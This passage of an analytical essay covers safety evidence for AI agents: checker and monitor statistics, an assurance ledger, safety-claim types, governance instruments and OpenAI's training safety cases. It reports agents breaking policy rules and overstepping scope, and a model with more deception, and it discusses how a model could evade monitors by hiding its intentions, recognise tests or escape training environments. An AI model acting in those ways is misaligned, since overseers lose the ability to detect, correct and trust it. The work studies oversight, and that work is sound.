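| Outcome check | 231 | 231 | 7 |
| Rule checker | 338 | 391 | 95 |
| Support checker | 117 | 401 | 5 |
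| Prefix monitor | 183 | 407 | 6 |

The running total counts flagged runs, not all of which are failures. The monitor was predicting the result of the outcome check, and the six runs that only the monitor flagged had all passed that check. By that standard they are false alarms, so the increase from 401 to 407 is not evidence of six more failures.

The rule checker found 540 violations, counting each rule at most once per run. Of these, 307 concern four rules that depend on which fault the benchmark's designers had planted, information the agent never received. Those 307 violations show that the agent skipped a check that the fault called for, but not that it ignored something it knew.

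### Why agreement can be misleading

The monitor and the outcome check flagged 161 of the same runs. If they had flagged runs independently, the expected overlap would be 93. Two accurate checkers with separate data would also agree more often than chance, so a large overlap does not by itself make one of them redundant. Here the agreement is weak confirmation because the monitor was trained on the outcome check's verdicts and picked up its blind spots. The monitor raised no alarm in the 30 runs where the agent restored a line after reading that the line's contract had ended. When Huang instead trained a monitor on violations of the rule against restoring such lines, it caught 22 of the 30 but also raised 42 false alarms.

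Shared assumptions can be harder to notice than shared labels. A second, separately written version of the rule checker agreed with the first on all 9,120 verdicts. Their agreement is good evidence against programming mistakes, but both versions use the same interpretation of the rules, so they would share any error in it.

The rule checker and the outcome check overlapped on 178 runs, close to the 171 expected from independent flags. They measure different things, and success at one says little about the other. Of the 225 runs that passed the outcome check, 160 broke at least one rule. Huang states the general relation as

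Pr(V) ≤ u + b,

where V is a rule violation, u is an upper bound on the probability of an outcome failure, and b is an upper bound on the probability of a violation that the outcome check passes. Those 160 runs are 35% of the recordings. Without separate evidence about b, even a perfect outcome score puts no useful limit on rule violations.

None of the four checkers flagged the remaining 49 runs. This doesn't show that the agent behaved well in them, because each checker tests for only one kind of failure. For example, someone could mislead an agent by showing it only selected true facts. All four checkers might pass that run, because the facts would be correct and every action could follow the rules. Finding such failures requires an independent audit, or a new checker for a property that somebody has first written down.

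### Established, addressed or unaddressed

Huang's assurance ledger is a list of claims with the evidence for each. Each entry specifies the system, the property, the runs that test the property, and the standard of proof. An exact standard requires the property to hold in every run of the system under stated assumptions. A suite standard requires no violations in a named set of recordings. A risk standard requires an upper bound on the violation rate, with a stated confidence and distribution.

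A claim is "established" if the evidence meets its standard for the right system. It is "addressed but not established" if one of the available methods could settle it but the evidence is missing or points the other way. It is "unaddressed" if no available method could settle it. These are some of the entries:

| Claim | Status | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The agent made at most one tool call per message in the recordings | Established | No violation in 456 runs |
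| The original agent never restores a line after reading that its contract has ended | Addressed but not established | 30 violations |
| The agent with a gate never does so | Established, under assumptions | The gate refuses every such call |
| The agent with a gate keeps the other 19 rules | Addressed but not established | Nobody has run the agent with the gate |
| The original agent's overall rate of rule violations is below a stated limit | Unaddressed | No method measures it for real use |
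| No agent restores a line whose contract has really ended | Unaddressed | No checker can see the true state of the contract |

The gate flagged no additional runs, so it would rank last in a comparison by number of failures found, but it was the only method that turned a count into a guarantee. That guarantee applies only to the gated agent. Combining it with test results from the original agent does not show that either agent follows the whole policy.

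The middle status, "addressed but not established", covers both a rule that the agent broke 30 times and a rule that nobody has tested, so readers also need to know why a rule has that status.

An "established" rule can also provide little assurance. Seven rules met the suite standard, which required only one relevant run and no violations. For the rule about tool calls, Huang calculates a 95% upper bound of 2.6% on the violation rate by treating the 114 tasks as independent. Treating all 456 runs as independent would give 0.66%, which is too low because the four runs of each task resemble each other. Another of the seven rules requires the agent to check a customer's data use before selling more data, and the agent that charged $2 for unneeded data had followed it.

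Adding a method cannot increase the number of unaddressed claims if the list of claims stays the same, but discovering a new requirement can increase it. A developer whose list of unaddressed claims gets longer may therefore be examining its agent more carefully than one whose list stays short.

The recordings show how the bookkeeping works, but they are weaker evidence of how well the checkers perform. Huang used simplified versions of published methods, one interpretation of one company's policy, and an agent that is old by 2026 standards. A model, not a person, audited the support checker's two tests. The ledger's logic also covers only properties of single runs, so it can't express a requirement that an agent behave the same way each time it repeats a task.

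### Five common safety claims

Many disputes about agent safety come from confusing one claim with another. In this table, X is something an agent might be able to do, and Y is something it must not do.

| Claim | Evidence required | Main assumptions | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent can do X | One confirmed success | The agent did not cheat, and the record names the version and the help it received | Proof that the recorded success was not genuine; later failures are not enough |
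| The agent did not do Y in n tests | Complete records of all n tests | The checker recognises Y, and nobody has left out a test | One overlooked case of Y in those records |
| The agent's rate of Y is below p | A large enough random sample of runs like those in use | Runs are independent, or the analysis corrects for grouping; the agent does not behave differently in tests | A sample that puts the rate above p with high confidence; one case of Y is usually not enough |
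| The agent cannot do Y through this interface | A proof or complete search that allows any request from the model | The formal model matches the software and covers the real starting states | One execution in which the agent does Y through the interface |
| The agent has no hidden objective | No accepted method can establish this; tests and internal evidence can make it more likely | The model does not recognise the tests, and probes track the objective itself | Reproducible evidence that the agent pursues a goal it conceals |

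The claim about n tests describes past results. It remains true after an accident, so a company can keep repeating it without lying, even when listeners take it as a promise about the future.

Seth and Sankarapu also sort claims by the evidence they need, and consider behavioural tests sufficient to set limits on bias and robustness. This somewhat overstates what the tests can establish, because such limits also depend on the sample and how well it represents use.

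A safety case doesn't always need the claim about hidden objectives. Seth and Sankarapu discuss control safety cases, in which a developer argues that the way it deploys a model keeps the risk low even if the model is misaligned. They respond that governance texts often concern the model itself. An argument from control could still provide most of the support in a safety case for an agent with tools as limited as the refund agent's.

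### What evaluations and laws cover

Current evaluations can support claims about the rate of common harms, but not about the rate of rare catastrophic ones. Kaur audited eight evaluation suites and found them adequate for the former but about 1,000 times too small for the latter. If a developer makes a single safety claim covering both, its tests therefore support only part of that claim.

Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, broadly the most capable ones, to evaluate those models with standardised protocols and tools that reflect the state of the art. The evaluation must include documented adversarial testing to identify and mitigate systemic risks. Providers must also assess and mitigate those risks, report serious incidents and maintain adequate cybersecurity.

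The article requires competent, documented testing but does not set a number of tests, a maximum violation rate or a minimum detection rate for red teams. A provider can therefore meet the testing duty without showing that any harm is rarer than a stated rate. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* treats the Act's systemic risks together with the catastrophic risks in California's SB-53, a transparency law for frontier developers. The framework covers models that OpenAI has deployed externally and, in some cases, internal models that might get around oversight.

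Seth and Sankarapu coded 21 governance instruments by whether an outside party could check the safety claims behind them. This is separate from compliance, since a company can satisfy a law with documents that no outsider could verify. They call a claim "fragile" if no independent party can reproduce the check, or if the evidence does not justify inferring the claim from the measurements.

For each instrument, they recorded what it literally requires and what evidence it accepts. They then inferred what would have to be true of a model for the requirement to make sense, and judged what access outside evaluators can routinely get. Green means outsiders can already verify the claims, amber means better access could in principle close the gap, and red means verification needs access outsiders do not currently have.

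The table has three red entries, 16 amber, one that is part green and part amber, and one without a colour. The text gives the number of red entries as four, apparently because SB-1047, a vetoed Californian bill, is counted twice. The part-green entry is Singapore's AI Verify, a testing toolkit that is mostly limited to properties tests can measure.

The colours depend heavily on judgement. Article 55 and SB-53 are both coded as accepting behavioural tests plus documentation, yet Article 55 is amber and SB-53 is red. Seth and Sankarapu explain the red rating by inferring that SB-53's reports presuppose claims about hidden objectives and loss of control, which such evidence can't verify. The same inference seems possible for Article 55. They checked only four of the 21 entries against the primary legal text, acknowledge that the coding is partly normative, and invite others to repeat it.

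Changing the most debatable colours does not alter the paper's conclusion that outsiders cannot fully verify any of the coded instruments. But that conclusion depends largely on reading claims about hidden properties into texts that may not state them. The paper recommends that laws separate claims that tests can support from claims about the absence of hidden properties, and set different standards of evidence for each. This recommendation is sound even without the colours.

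### OpenAI's safety cases for training

In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, OpenAI proposed that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and learns from the scores it receives. OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that it is hard to make them as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power.

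The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer in three key ways* describes the main recommendations, which cover training but not deployment. Some concern properties of ordinary software, such as storing transcripts where nobody can rewrite them and hiding a model's step-by-step reasoning from automatic graders. Engineers could exhaustively check the permissions behind both rules, although this would not cover someone who obtains an administrator's password.

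Most of the other recommendations lead to claims that rest on samples:

- Agents and people review training tasks so that models do not earn rewards for cheating. Unless they find every exploitable task, the review only limits how many remain.
- A live monitor should detect a high share of misaligned actions. Developers can estimate that share only from examples they already know about.
- Intermediate versions of the model try to escape from the training environment. If they fail, the strength of the evidence depends on how likely they were to find a way out that existed.
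- Developers track how often models recognise tests, and set limits that block further training. A model may recognise a test without showing it.

In July, OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reported that limited internal use of a long-running model had revealed failures that its pre-deployment evaluations had missed. OpenAI paused access and built new evaluations from those failures. In August, OpenAI was keeping its largest planned training run on hold while it tested behaviour and safeguards at a smaller scale. Such tests can reveal problems cheaply, but the larger model is a different system under the rules of Huang's ledger, so its safety argument needs a reason to expect that the results will carry over.

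Sampled tests are more decisive when they count against a model. Tests of GPT-6.1 Astra found more deception than in its predecessor and a tendency to exceed its authorised scope, and OpenAI cancelled the release. The blogger thezvi discusses both that decision and the safety-case proposal in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*. He is unsure whether the proposal would be enough, but thinks fully implementing it would put developers "miles ahead of where we are today".

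OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says the company had introduced safety cases as a working process by 18 November. A model now needs a safety review before it moves from research to internal use, and again before release. In the argument behind these reviews, OpenAI relies mainly on isolation and monitoring during training, when it is least sure of the model's alignment. Alignment and controls on the whole system matter more as the model gains access to the outside world.

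The claim that models in training have no live internet access is partly about network configuration, so engineers could check every route the configuration allows. OpenAI also has teams of its strongest models continuously try to break out, which can find routes that the configuration does not show. There is reason for caution about the internal evidence, because outside reviewers METR and Redwood Research found new weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems and had not verified the fixes, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

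OpenAI argues that several layers of protection reduce its dependence on any one of them, but this holds only to the extent that the layers fail independently. OpenAI's monitors use both a model's actions and its written reasoning. If alignment tests rely on the same reasoning, a model that learns to leave its intentions out of it could both pass the tests and evade the monitors. A safety case should therefore report how often the monitors detect misbehavior when the written reasoning doesn't reveal the model's intentions.

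On 30 November, OpenAI proposed that the whole industry limit how far AI can surpass human capabilities until developers demonstrate sufficient safeguards. Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports that the first threshold would concern whether developers can reliably monitor a model's behaviour. OpenAI suggested using perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, alongside other evaluations to set common benchmarks. Perplexity could help decide when a model is capable enough for the threshold to apply, but it is not evidence that a monitor works. To test the monitor, a developer has to plant violations and count how many it misses.
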